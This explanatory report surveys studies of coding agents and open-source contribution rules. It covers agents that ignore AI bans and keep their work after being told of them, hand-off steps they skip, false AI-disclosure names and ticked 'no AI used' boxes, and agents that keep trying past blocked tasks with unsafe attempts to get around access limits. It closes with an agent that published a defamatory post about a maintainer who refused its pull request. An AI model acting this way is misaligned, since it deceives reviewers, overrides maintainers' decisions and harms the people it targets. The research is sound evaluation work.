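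Some projects split their rules between files. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Its ban and human-only steps are in AGENTS.md, but its disclosure and testing rules are in the contributing guide and the pull-request template. An agent that reads only the files its harness loads will miss the disclosure and testing rules.

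Other rules are outside the repository. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found that the CONTRIBUTING.md file of FastAPI, another web framework, links to separate documentation. An agent without internet access can't follow the link. Templates can also mislead, because much of their text is in comments that GitHub's website hides. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, warn that a reader who sees only the visible part may take a rule to mean its opposite.

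Rules also conflict across projects. Dang and colleagues point out that Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, a third web framework, forbids one. Django's tracker uses the number to close the ticket, but *Creating a Pull Request*, a copy of the contributing page for Flask and related projects, explains that issue numbers make GitHub's pages noisy and hard to follow. An older guide, Pallets' *How to contribute to Flask*, told contributors to put "Fixes #123" in the commit message, so a model that learned the rule from old web pages would break Flask's current one.

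Projects also have conflicting rules about how to disclose an agent's help. A *trailer* is a labelled line at the end of a commit message, and coding agents commonly add a "Co-authored-by" trailer that names them. Apache Kafka accepts that trailer as disclosure. RustPython forbids it and asks for "Assisted-by" instead, and Requests makes contributors remove any trailer that credits a language model as co-author. An agent that always discloses its work the same way will therefore break some projects' rules. The Requests rule also hides agents' work from researchers who search for Claude Code's credit line.

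Hora and colleagues classified the 245 policies along with those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3 percent permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9 percent forbade it. Nearly half (48.8 percent) required disclosure, and 67.3 percent required close human involvement, such as a contributor who has reviewed the code and can explain it. AI-written comments and discussion were forbidden by 78 policies (27.8 percent), at least 36 of which did not forbid AI-written code. In projects with such policies, an agent may be allowed to write a fix but would break the rules by replying to a reviewer.

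These policies are also new. The team tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files. Projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. An agent therefore has to read the current file, because it can't rely on what its model learned in training.

### RepoComplianceBench

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called RepoComplianceBench to test whether agents look for these rules and follow them. They started from 455 written rules in 102 communities and selected 106 simple, recently closed issues from 49 repositories. In each task, the agent received an issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, with the rule already in place. The agent had to produce commits and a pull-request description. The request to fix the issue didn't mention the rule.

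Each task tested one of four types of rule, which the team adapted from an earlier study of how 67 projects govern AI contributions, Yang and He (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*:

- *Refuse*: the project bans AI contributions. The agent complied only if it declined and gave the ban as its reason.
- *Disclose*: the contributor must state that AI helped. The agent complied if it named its real vendor.
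- *Verify*: the contributor must run certain checks. The agent complied if it ran them, even if they failed.
- *Handoff*: a human must perform a particular step, such as opening the pull request. The agent complied if it stopped and left that step to a person.

Disclose and verify are *additive rules*, which give the agent something extra to do, while refuse and handoff are *restraint rules*, which require it not to act.

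The agents first worked unaided. In the "reminder" condition, the team added one sentence to AGENTS.md telling the agent to comply with the project's AI policy. In the "quote" condition, they added the rule word for word. In the "feedback" condition, an agent that had broken the rule while working unaided got one message in the same session naming the rule and telling it to fix its submission. Automatic checks checked simple facts, and a language model judged the rest using written criteria the team had tested against human labels.

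The table gives the share of runs that complied, with each model's harness in brackets. In the feedback rows, the share appears to include runs that had complied without any message.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex) | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
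| | Quote | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quote | 20% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quote | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Handoff | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
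| | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents rarely looked for the rules on their own. In 347 runs where the harness didn't already load the rule, they opened the file containing it in only 12 (3.5 percent), a failure called the *discovery gap*. They broke the rule in 248 of the 347 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file. The other six violations came from the 12 runs where they had opened it, so finding the rule didn't guarantee that they followed it.

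The discovery gap also means that much of the compliance without a quoted rule came from habit. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92 percent of runs, apparently because it usually runs tests anyway, and quoting the rule did not change that figure. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely ran them, with or without the quoted rule. Quoting the rule improved disclosure more, except with DeepSeek.

A direct message worked much better than text in a file, but mainly for additive rules. Across the four agents, it corrected 58 of 62 verification failures and 64 of 86 disclosure failures, but only 13 of 117 failures to refuse and 3 of 37 failures to hand off. GPT-5.5 did not withdraw its work in any of the 30 cases where a message told it about the ban. According to the paper's abstract, the agents never refused under any condition. This is slightly too strong, because GPT-5.5 refused once after a reminder and three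 times when AGENTS.md quoted the ban.

The handoff results come from only 9 or 10 valid runs per agent. Yang and colleagues couldn't estimate how a reminder or a quotation affected these results, probably because the harness already loaded the rule in nearly all of these tasks. If so, the agents that did the human's step did it even though they had the rule in context.

### False disclosure

An agent can also follow a disclosure rule but give the maintainer false information. When Yang and colleagues told agents to disclose their use of AI, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed the pull request as "Claude" or "Claude Code (claude-opus)", even though neither model is made by Anthropic. Feedback brought GPT-5.3-Codex to only 55 percent on disclosure because asking for a disclosure didn't stop it from giving the wrong name.

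Yang and colleagues attribute these errors to harnesses that let the model write the disclosure itself. The projects' own examples may also contribute. RustPython illustrates its rule with a trailer naming Claude Code and a version of Claude Sonnet, and an agent that copies the example would sign as Claude. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, an agent that gave a false name found the rule and misapplied it, without intending to hide anything.

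Some agents also ticked a box in the pull-request template stating that no AI was used. Leaving the box empty would have broken the disclosure rule too, but ticking it adds a false statement that the reader will attribute to the operator. This could have consequences for the operator. For example, the maintainers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed AI use. A reviewer may also read the code less carefully if they believe a person wrote it.

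A simple automatic check would miss both problems, because it could confirm that a pull request contains the word "Claude" or a ticked box but couldn't verify that either was accurate. False names could also lead a study that relies on credit lines to count a Codex pull request as one of Claude Code's.

Signing off a commit raises a similar problem. Many projects require a "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors personally certify that they have the right to submit the code. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, described three pull requests with small fixes in which Claude had apparently signed off the commits on its user's behalf and added itself as co-author. The fixes were correct, but Neil closed all three, mainly because they seemed to have little to do with the project. Neil inferred the agent's role from the pull requests alone, and the user may have approved every line. Because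 a maintainer can't tell, a sign-off is weak evidence that a person has checked anything.

### SWE-CC

RepoComplianceBench tests only rules about AI. Dang and colleagues built SWE-CC, a benchmark that covers contribution rules in general, most of which apply equally to people. They had Claude Opus 5 extract 1,759 separate rules from the documentation of the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench Verified. The model then wrote a short program, called a *checker*, for each of the 823 rules that were mandatory and left evidence a program could inspect.

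One of the simplest checkers tests a rule from SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy's guide contains this sentence about commit messages: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". The model split it into a condition (the agent makes a commit) and a requirement (the first line of the message has at most 71 characters). The rule stayed in the benchmark because a program can read the message, the agent controls what it contains, and the sentence is an order rather than a suggestion. The finished checker counts the characters in the first line of each of the agent's commit messages. If the agent made no commit, the rule doesn't apply and the checker returns neither a pass nor a fail.

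Most of the rules are harder to check, so 529 of the 823 checkers use an approximation. For example, Django's rule is that commit messages use the past tense, and the checker for that rule looks for a verb ending in "-ed" or one of 118 irregular forms such as "made". It agreed with a human reader on 99.6 percent of 3,661 commits. Two software engineers reviewed a sample of 150 checkers. Based on their verdicts, the team estimates that about 87 percent of all the checkers correctly encode their rule. Most of the faulty ones apply a rule too widely.

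The team then ran four models in two harnesses on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In half of the 8,000 runs, the prompt gave the web address of the project's guidelines and told the agent to read them before starting. In the other half, the prompt pointed to a local file listing the extracted rules.

When given only the web address, the agents fixed the bug in 75 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the model and harness, but violated 43.1 percent of the applicable rules. About 22 rules applied in a typical run, and the checkers could determine whether the agent had followed about 18 of them. In runs that fixed the bug, the agent broke 7.7 rules on average.

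Many agents ignored the instruction to read the guidelines, even though the operator had told them where the rules were. Agents tried to open the guidelines in 28.9 percent of runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6 percent, partly because the harness cut off long output. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in three quarters of its runs with one harness, whereas Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4 percent with either harness.

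Giving agents the rules in a local file raised compliance by an average of 8.75 percentage points, to about 66 percent, with almost no effect on how many bugs they fixed. Agents opened the file in 91.6 percent of runs, so most of the remaining violations happened with the rules in the model's context. Compliance with commit-message rules improved the most, from about 62 to 89 percent. Compliance with programming-style rules barely changed from about 84 percent, presumably because the models already write in the style that most Python projects require.

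Compliance was lowest for rules about AI use, at about 18 percent when agents got only the web address and 29 percent when they got the local file. This is partly because the benchmark includes 18 checkers, mostly for AI rules, that an agent working alone can't pass. They require something only a human can do, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change. Rules about AI use make up only 37 of the 823 rules but about 40 percent of the violations in the runs that gave only the web address. Without them, the violation rate falls from 43 to about 33 percent. The overall rate is therefore high partly because no human took part, but a third is still high for code that works.

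Dang and colleagues also report that 50.3 percent of the violations in successful runs occurred before the agent packaged its final submission. For example, an agent might commit without first running the tests. A reviewer who reads only the patch will miss such violations, because the patch looks the same either way. But the benchmark's criteria also put violations of AI-disclosure rules in this group, because a checker needs the record of the run to judge them. Some of the 50.3 percent may therefore be missing disclosures in a description that the agent wrote at the end of the run.

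Also, the tasks are old GitHub issues, but the rules come from documentation that the team collected in 2026. An agent that carefully imitated the surrounding code could therefore break a rule that the project adopted after that code was written.

### Why agents keep work that breaks a rule

Yang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that agents follow instructions that extend their existing work, such as running a test or adding a line to the description, but are less likely to follow instructions that reverse it. They suggest that training may be the cause, because it rewards coding agents for finishing tasks and probably never for deciding that they shouldn't do one. They also argue that stronger models are less likely to follow these instructions because they are better at finishing tasks.

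The feedback results support part of this. All four agents received the same kind of message after breaking a rule, but they corrected 58 of 62 verification failures and only 13 of 117 failures to refuse. That difference is much too large to be chance. However, the message came from the harness, so the results don't show what an agent would do after a maintainer's refusal.

The explanation fits the quote condition less well, because the ban was in AGENTS.md from the start of the session, before the agent had written any code to reverse. Agents still refused the task in only 3 of 116 runs. They may instead resist any instruction that would leave the requested task undone, whether or not they have started it. This would also cover handoff rules. But quoting a verification rule had no effect either, and running a test doesn't reverse any work, so some failures in this condition probably happened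 because the agent paid little attention to the file.

The claim about stronger models has much weaker support. The best comparison is between the two models that ran in Codex: GPT-5.5 withdrew in 0 of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. GPT-5.5 was the only model to refuse when AGENTS.md quoted the ban, which is evidence against the claim. Sonnet's 7 withdrawals in 30 cases are harder to attribute to chance, so the models or their harnesses probably differ, but the difference may not be due to model strength.

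The samples were also small, so the true rates may not be zero. The refusal rate could be as high as 11.6 percent even though there were no refusals in 30 runs, and the handoff rate could be as high as 33.6 percent even though there were no handoffs in nine. The results suggest that these agents seldom restrained themselves, but not that they never would. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date.

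A more serious problem is that the agents had no real project to submit to. The benchmark counted commits and a completed description in a sandbox as a submission. In practice, an operator often decides whether to submit a finished patch, and is free to fix a bug in a private copy of a project that bans AI contributions. An agent that fixed the bug and warned its operator not to submit the patch would arguably have respected the ban, but the benchmark would have marked it as a violation. This objection is weaker in the feedback condition, where the agent kept its contribution after receiving a message about the ban. It also doesn't apply to many of the unaided runs, where the agent hadn't read the rule and so couldn't have warned its operator about it.

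One could also object that a ban applies to the operator and not the tool, so an agent that writes a forbidden patch is no more at fault than a text editor would be. Projects often write their policies this way, and 43.4 percent of those that Hora and colleagues studied make the human contributor accountable. The compiler project LLVM treats the contributor as the author of everything they submit, whatever tools they used. Google's benchmark library also gives the contributor sole responsibility in *Add AGENTS.md*, the change that introduced its instruction file.

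The operator should answer for the pull request, but some projects also restrict what agents may do. LLVM bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval, and a Google library prohibits fully autonomous contributions unless it has explicitly allowed them. Other projects write instructions for the agent itself. llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md* directs the agent to tell its user that the project doesn't accept AI-generated pull requests. An operator who has never opened the contributing guide may depend on the agent to find such a ban, so a useful agent would at least report it before starting work.

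### Which rules need enforcement outside the agent

Projects can leave most additive rules to the agent if they put those rules in a file that the harness loads and check the result automatically. SWE-CC scores a whole run in about a fifth of a second or less without using a language model, so a project could add a similar check to its continuous integration. A short message naming the broken rule would give the agent a chance to fix the violation before a reviewer looks at the pull request. In RepoComplianceBench, that kind of message worked far better than quoting the rule in advance.

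Disclosure needs more than a check, because a check can't easily detect a false name. Yang and colleagues recommend that the harness fill in the model's identity, which it already has. That would prevent false vendor names, but the agent would still have to read the project's rules to choose between "Assisted-by", "Co-authored-by" and no trailer. Vague rules are also a problem. Hora and Robbes found projects that required disclosure only for "significant" or "meaningful" use of AI. The game engine Godot gives agents a clearer threshold than most projects do by presuming that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial.

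Restraint rules need a control that the model can't override. Yang and colleagues suggest required human reviews, merge-blocking checks and bots that close AI-authored pull requests. They think nothing inside the harness can fix restraint failures, which is too pessimistic. Messages from the harness mostly failed, but the harness also runs every command the model requests, so it can hold a command that opens a pull request or signs off a commit until the operator confirms it. That would enforce many handoff rules even if the model never learned to stop on its own.

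Bans are harder to enforce because a project must first recognise that a contribution is AI-written, and the line crediting an agent may be missing or false. A written ban alone is also easy to miss. In December 2025, Quévremont (2025) added a rule against agent-submitted pull requests to a project's CONTRIBUTING.md after agent-generated submissions had burdened its reviewers. Quévremont described the rule as temporary until the project found a technical solution. Agents rarely open that file, so people probably saw the rule more often than agents did.

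*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that projects need to turn such statements of intent into procedures, with required evidence, confirmation from the contributor and conditions that block a submission. LLVM, for example, bans using AI for issues labelled "good first issue", and could make contributors confirm that they wrote the fix themselves. The confirmation would have to come from the person's own account in a step the agent can't perform, or the agent might tick the box itself.

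A ban might also work better if it gives the agent something to do, such as "Tell your user that this project doesn't accept AI-generated pull requests." This wording resembles the additive rules that agents follow more often, though neither benchmark tested it. It wouldn't stop an operator who wants to submit anyway, but it could inform those who would respect the ban if they knew about it.

Many projects require contributors to understand the code they submit, but no automatic check can confirm that they do. A reviewer can test this only by asking about the change. In projects that forbid AI-written comments, the agent's operator must then answer personally.

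## Carrying on when the agent should stop

Most of the agents in RepoComplianceBench kept their work even after they received a message that the project banned it. This is an example of *over-persistence*, which means continuing to act after the available evidence or a person with authority has settled that the agent should stop. The table shows three situations where this happens, using invented versions of the change to the empty configuration file.

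| Situation | What settles the matter | Useful perseverance | Over-persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is blocked | The source folder is read-only, and only an administrator can change that | Finding out why the edit failed | Trying forty more ways to write to the folder |
| The task is finished | The program now stops with a clear error, and the tests pass | Testing one case that nobody has checked | Rerunning the same tests, then rewriting the fix |
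| Somebody has said no | A maintainer closes the pull request because the project doesn't want the change | Asking once for the reason, or correcting a factual mistake | Resubmitting the change, or putting pressure on the maintainer |

When a task is blocked or finished, the agent should continue only if another step could still improve the result, given what it has already seen. It makes sense to retry after a dropped connection, which often comes back, but retrying won't make an administrator's folder writable. When a maintainer refuses a change, more effort might well work, because a tired maintainer may merge it just to end the argument. The agent should still stop, because the decision belongs to the maintainer.

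Continuing after a maintainer asks for revisions doesn't count as this failure, because the maintainer hasn't refused the work. Nor does breaking a project's ban that the agent never found, because the agent wasn't defying it. The opposite mistake is *premature handoff*, in which the agent gives up or asks for help before trying reasonable steps that would have worked.

### Blocked tasks

In the dotnet/runtime thread of May 2025, Copilot kept writing tests for code it couldn't build. Public threads like this seldom show what information the agent had at each point. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that does show this.

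The study began with 102 repair tasks from ten Python repositories, all solvable under normal conditions, and then introduced one of twelve faults into the agent's working environment. The agent could run commands, edit files and submit its work, and the submission tool let it mark the work as unverified and explain why. Each run was limited to 80 steps. This limit rarely cut off normal work, since 98.5 percent of runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within it.

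The right response depends on the fault:

- *Persistent barriers* (six faults, such as a read-only folder or a full disk) need outside help, so the agent should report the problem and stop.
- *Verification limits* (three faults, such as unreadable test files) still allow a fix, which the agent should save and report as untested.
- *Temporary faults* (two) clear after one or two failed calls, so the agent should try again.
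- In the last condition, the reported bug is already gone, and the agent should say so and change nothing.

An agent should retry after an error that may be temporary, but give up when it meets a barrier that retrying won't remove.

For each fault except the temporary ones, a card that the agent can't see lists the evidence that would justify a conclusion. The benchmark defines t\* as the first step by which the agent's own tool output has included all of this evidence. For a missing package, for example, the evidence is a failed import and a failed attempt to install or download the package. If the sandbox stops responding, t\* is the third failed call in a row, because the temporary version of that fault produces the same error twice and then clears. The benchmark counts the agent's tool calls after t\* and records whether the agent used up its 80 steps, whether it made unsafe requests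 and how it ended the run.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a library for processing database queries. The source folder was read-only and belonged to root, the administrator account. The agent ran into this problem at step 12, and by step 13 it had enough evidence that only somebody with higher privileges could restore access. (The paper's opening illustration puts this at step 5, but its record of the run gives step 13.) The agent made 67 more tool calls. It retried the write, edited a throwaway copy of the code and, at step 69, made its first unsafe request. It stopped only because it reached the 80-step limit. Chen and colleagues also divide the number of calls after t\*, here step 13, by the number of steps left. The result is 67 / (80 − 13) = 1, which means the agent used all its remaining steps on a task it couldn't finish.

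That run was extreme, but agents often carried on well past t\*. Across eight models, agents reached t\* in 98.6 percent of runs with a persistent barrier. On average, they reached it after about 7.5 steps and then made another 38.9 calls. Only 20.3 percent of the runs ended within ten steps of t\*, and 34.0 percent used up all 80 steps. Some agents mostly repeated themselves. When the sandbox had stopped responding for good, 79 percent of Kimi K2.5's later calls were exact copies of earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its commands more, with only 6 percent exact copies, but went on for just as long.

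Some of the calls after t\* may have been worthwhile. An agent that can't edit a file can still read the code and tell its operator how to fix the bug. Also, t\* shows only that the evidence met the benchmark's rule, which Chen and colleagues say doesn't prove that repair is impossible. The case for stopping is weakest when a package is missing. In a later experiment on other tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed the bug without asking for help in 46 of the 90 runs with a missing package and a known result, so carrying on was the right choice in those runs. But missing packages account for only 6 percent of the persistent-barrier runs in the main study, and in the later experiment no run got past any of the other five barriers unaided.

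### What an escalation tool changes

*Escalation* means stopping to report a problem to a human and ask for specific help. Chen and colleagues repeated every run, but gave agents an extra tool that files a ticket for a human and ends the run, and told them to use it for lasting infrastructure problems. Agents reached t\* at the same point as before, but made an average of 17.5 calls after it instead of 38.9. The share of runs that ran out of steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and the share that ended within ten steps of t\* rose from 20.3 to 45.7 percent.

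On the sqlparse task, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached t\* at step 12 but made 30 more calls before filing a ticket at step 43. In the ticket, it explained that the folder belonged to root, listed the failed attempts and asked for write permission.

The experiment added the tool and the instruction together, so it can't show which made the difference. The instruction may have mattered more, because the agents already had an honest way to stop. Without the new tool, they ended about half of the persistent-barrier runs by submitting their work as unverified.

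The models differed greatly in runs with a persistent barrier, as the table shows. The first column of figures gives the share of tasks each model solved when there was no fault.

| Model | Solved with no fault | Calls after t\*, no tool | Change with tool | Out of steps, no tool | Out of steps, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0% | 0% |
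| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56.2 | −42.4 | 41% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 59.5 | −30.4 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 21.9 | −4.2 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 14.6 | −0.9 | 1% | 0% |

The GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps, while Haiku and Kimi nearly always did until they had the tool. The Qwen models seldom ran out of steps, but they rarely asked for help. They tended to submit their work as unverified, and the smaller one filed a ticket in only 19.7 percent of runs. None of the eight models is its maker's newest, so these figures describe mid-2026 at best.

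Chen and colleagues also counted *unsafe requests*, in which an agent tried to get around access limits or tamper with the project's tests. The count includes requests that the system refused. Without the tool, 18.0 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's persistent-barrier runs contained at least one such request. The rate was between 3 and 5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5, and below 1 percent for the other four models.

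Every unsafe request came after t\*. This is not very surprising, because an agent has nothing to get around until it meets the fault, and in the sqlparse run the evidence was complete one step after that. With the tool, the share of runs with an unsafe request after t\* fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. Part of that drop must come from the runs being shorter, since an agent that stops at step 43 can't do anything unsafe at step 69. The drop is good for operators whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that the agents became more careful while they were still working.

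The tool also led a few agents to stop too soon. In one of the temporary faults, the sandbox rejected two calls and then recovered. Ten of the 816 runs with this fault ended in a ticket, nine of them from GPT-5.6 Terra and one from Kimi K2.5. All ten left an empty patch, and in each the first failure came from the editing tool. Fourteen other runs by these two models began the same way but carried on, and all 14 produced a patch. Eight of those patches passed the hidden tests, which suggests that about six of the ten runs that ended in a ticket would have succeeded if they had continued. Ten of the 14 runs never went back to the editing tool and worked from the command line instead, so switching tools can be a reasonable alternative to retrying.

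On this benchmark, six lost repairs seem minor compared with the more than 1,100 runs that no longer ended by running out of steps. But the benchmark's mix of faults doesn't reflect how often each occurs in practice. If most real faults are brief, premature handoffs will matter more, especially on a pull request, where an unnecessary question can delay the work by a day.

### A monitor for agents that don't ask

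Since Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the escalation tool, Chen and colleagues tried adding a simple monitor to its harness. The monitor follows fixed rules and reads only what the agent can see. For example, if an edit fails, a listing shows that the file belongs to root, and the system refuses a request to change its permissions, the monitor adds a reminder to the agent's context that lists these three facts and asks the agent to review what work is still possible. It also offers a ticket form with the errors and attempted commands filled in. The agent can ignore both the reminder and the form.

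The team tested this on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with five persistent barriers. If the agent filed a ticket, a script removed the barrier and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. With the monitor, the agent asked for help in 42.5 percent of runs, up from 16.3 percent, and eventually fixed the bug in 21.8 percent, up from 7.6 percent.

More than half of the gain came from one barrier, source code that the agent couldn't write to, where successful repairs rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. The monitor deliberately sent no reminders about an unresponsive sandbox, because repeated connection errors alone don't show whether a failure is lasting or brief. Successful repairs in those runs fell from 32 to 26. The monitor also sent no reminders in runs without a fault, so it didn't interrupt normal work.

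Help arrived instantly in this experiment, but an operator might not respond until the next morning, so the gain would come more slowly in practice. A ticket is still more useful than an unverified patch if somebody eventually reads it. In a follow-up version, the harness itself retried failed calls, which did not significantly change how many tasks the agent solved. The agent had already recovered from every temporary sandbox fault on its own.

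### What the tickets leave out

A ticket is only useful if the recipient can act on it without rereading the whole run. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra judge 3,149 tickets from persistent-barrier runs without telling it which model had written each one. It rated 74.1 percent as sufficient to begin a handoff and the rest as partly sufficient.

Nearly all of the tickets fully described the barrier, the help needed and the point at which work could resume. But 35.7 percent didn't fully describe the agent's own progress, such as which edits it had saved or what it had tested. Almost all of the tickets that fell short had this omission. On a pull request, a maintainer would know that the tests couldn't run, but not whether the fix on the branch was complete.

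Models that escalated more often didn't necessarily write better tickets. Kimi K2.5 filed a ticket in 82.0 percent of runs, but only 52.7 percent of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder-30B filed far fewer, and 86.9 percent of them were sufficient. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 92.1 percent, but it was also the judge. It may have favoured tickets written in its own style even with the names hidden, and the team didn't measure whether people would agree with its ratings. It also gave these ratings without seeing the runs, so a ticket could score well and still be wrong. The paper recommends asking for saved changes, unfinished work and test results in separate fields, a simple change that should help whatever the true figures are.

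### Finished tasks

ImpasseBench also tested what agents do when there is nothing to fix. If the reported bug was already gone, the correct response was to say so and submit an empty patch. Agents did this in 10.7 percent of runs without the escalation tool and 11.5 percent with it. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped early at most barriers, but without the tool it never gave the correct response to a missing bug. In the follow-up experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B received 102 tasks whose bugs had already been fixed, and its final code failed the official tests in 16 of them, which suggests that an agent can do harm by assuming every issue needs a change.

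More often, the agent has written the fix itself and doesn't recognise that the work is done. In November 2026, Yang, Xue and colleagues studied this in *Done, But Still Working*, using about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They reconstructed the patch after each command and scored it with the benchmark's tests, which are hidden from the agent. This let them tell when a patch first became correct and whether later work improved or broke it.

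The project's own tests passed during 60 percent of the runs in which the study's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, used a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. The agent then ran 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. These commands made up 42 percent of the cost of the runs where the tests had passed. In 80 to 87 percent of those runs, the agent submitted the same patch it had when the tests first passed.

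When the tests first passed, the team also asked the agent whether it would submit now. It said yes in 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases. In 61 to 72 percent of the cases where it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests. Stopping whenever the agent said yes would have changed the cost by less than 1 percent.

The agent may carry on because it can't tell when it has finished, or because it hardly considers the question. When asked whether it had finished, it mostly ignored the question and issued its next test command. In the first attempt, which limited answers to a few words, only 3 of the 439 replies contained a decision, because the agent began each one in its usual working format. Habit clearly plays a part, but the same model was still too cautious as a separate judge in a new conversation, which removed the habit and showed it only the issue, the patch and the test result.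 It asked for more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests.

That caution has some basis, because in this harness 25 to 34 percent of the runs that passed the project's tests did so with a patch that failed the hidden ones. But carrying on seldom helped, and only 2 to 6 percent later arrived at a correct patch. Yang and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the agent's opinion and stops the run once the tests have passed twice on the same patch. In a repeat test on 386 new runs, the rule saved 22.8 percent of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

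The same rule did more damage in SWE-agent, a fuller harness in which Qwen3.6-27B works for nearly twice as many steps. The team breaks the loss down into three factors:

change in solved tasks = −(share of runs the rule stops) × (share of those whose patch would have changed later) × (net repairs per changed patch)

"Net repairs" are the patches that later work would have fixed minus those it would have broken. Stopping SWE-agent early saved 54.2 percent of the cost but lost about 2.8 points (−0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08). Later changes were about as likely to help in mini-SWE-agent, but the agent made them in only 10 percent of the stopped runs, so the loss was 0.3 points with all runs combined. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed. Stopping it the first time its tests passed saved 19.0 percent of the cost and raised the share of solved tasks by 1.7 points.

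It is therefore hard to tell from the number of extra commands alone whether an agent is carrying on too long. Two more test runs may be wasteful in one harness and worthwhile in another. On a pull request, extra testing mostly costs the operator money, and the reviewer notices only if the agent also changes more code. The study covers open models with extended reasoning turned off where possible, so the figures may not apply to products such as Claude Code or Codex.

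### The matplotlib pull request

In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked the maintainer who had refused its contribution. The maintainer, Shambaugh, describes the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had been receiving many poor contributions from people using coding agents, and it required every new contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood the code.

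The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a harness that people can install on their own computers. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that, by default, OpenClaw has its agent read a checklist every 30 minutes and decide whether anything needs doing. An OpenClaw agent can therefore notice a closed pull request and react to it without anyone starting a new run.

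The software developer Willison (2026) identifies the contribution as pull request 31132, which addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue" about a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the pull request because of the rule about human involvement and because the maintainers had reserved the issue for new programmers to learn on. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the issue than the change itself would have taken. After more discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone.

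The agent replied in the thread with a link to a post dated 11 February on its own website. In the comment, which Willison reproduces, it told the maintainer to "Judge the code, not the coder." In the post, which was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh in its title, the agent claimed that fear of being replaced by AI had motivated the closure, and called the decision prejudice. To support this, it had looked through the maintainer's past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented some invented details as facts.

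The agent later apologised in the thread and in another post, but it kept submitting pull requests to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments on the dispute sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to the maintainer, and withdrew the article.

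The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment". In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator said they had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments on GitHub and blog about its work. When it told them about a comment, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it only to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the post. The account has since been inactive on GitHub.

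The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and contained the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator said they didn't know when that instruction had appeared.

Outsiders cannot verify how much of this is true. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The timing supports the first explanation. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, the post appeared eight hours into that stretch, and the research and writing happened faster than a person could have managed by hand.

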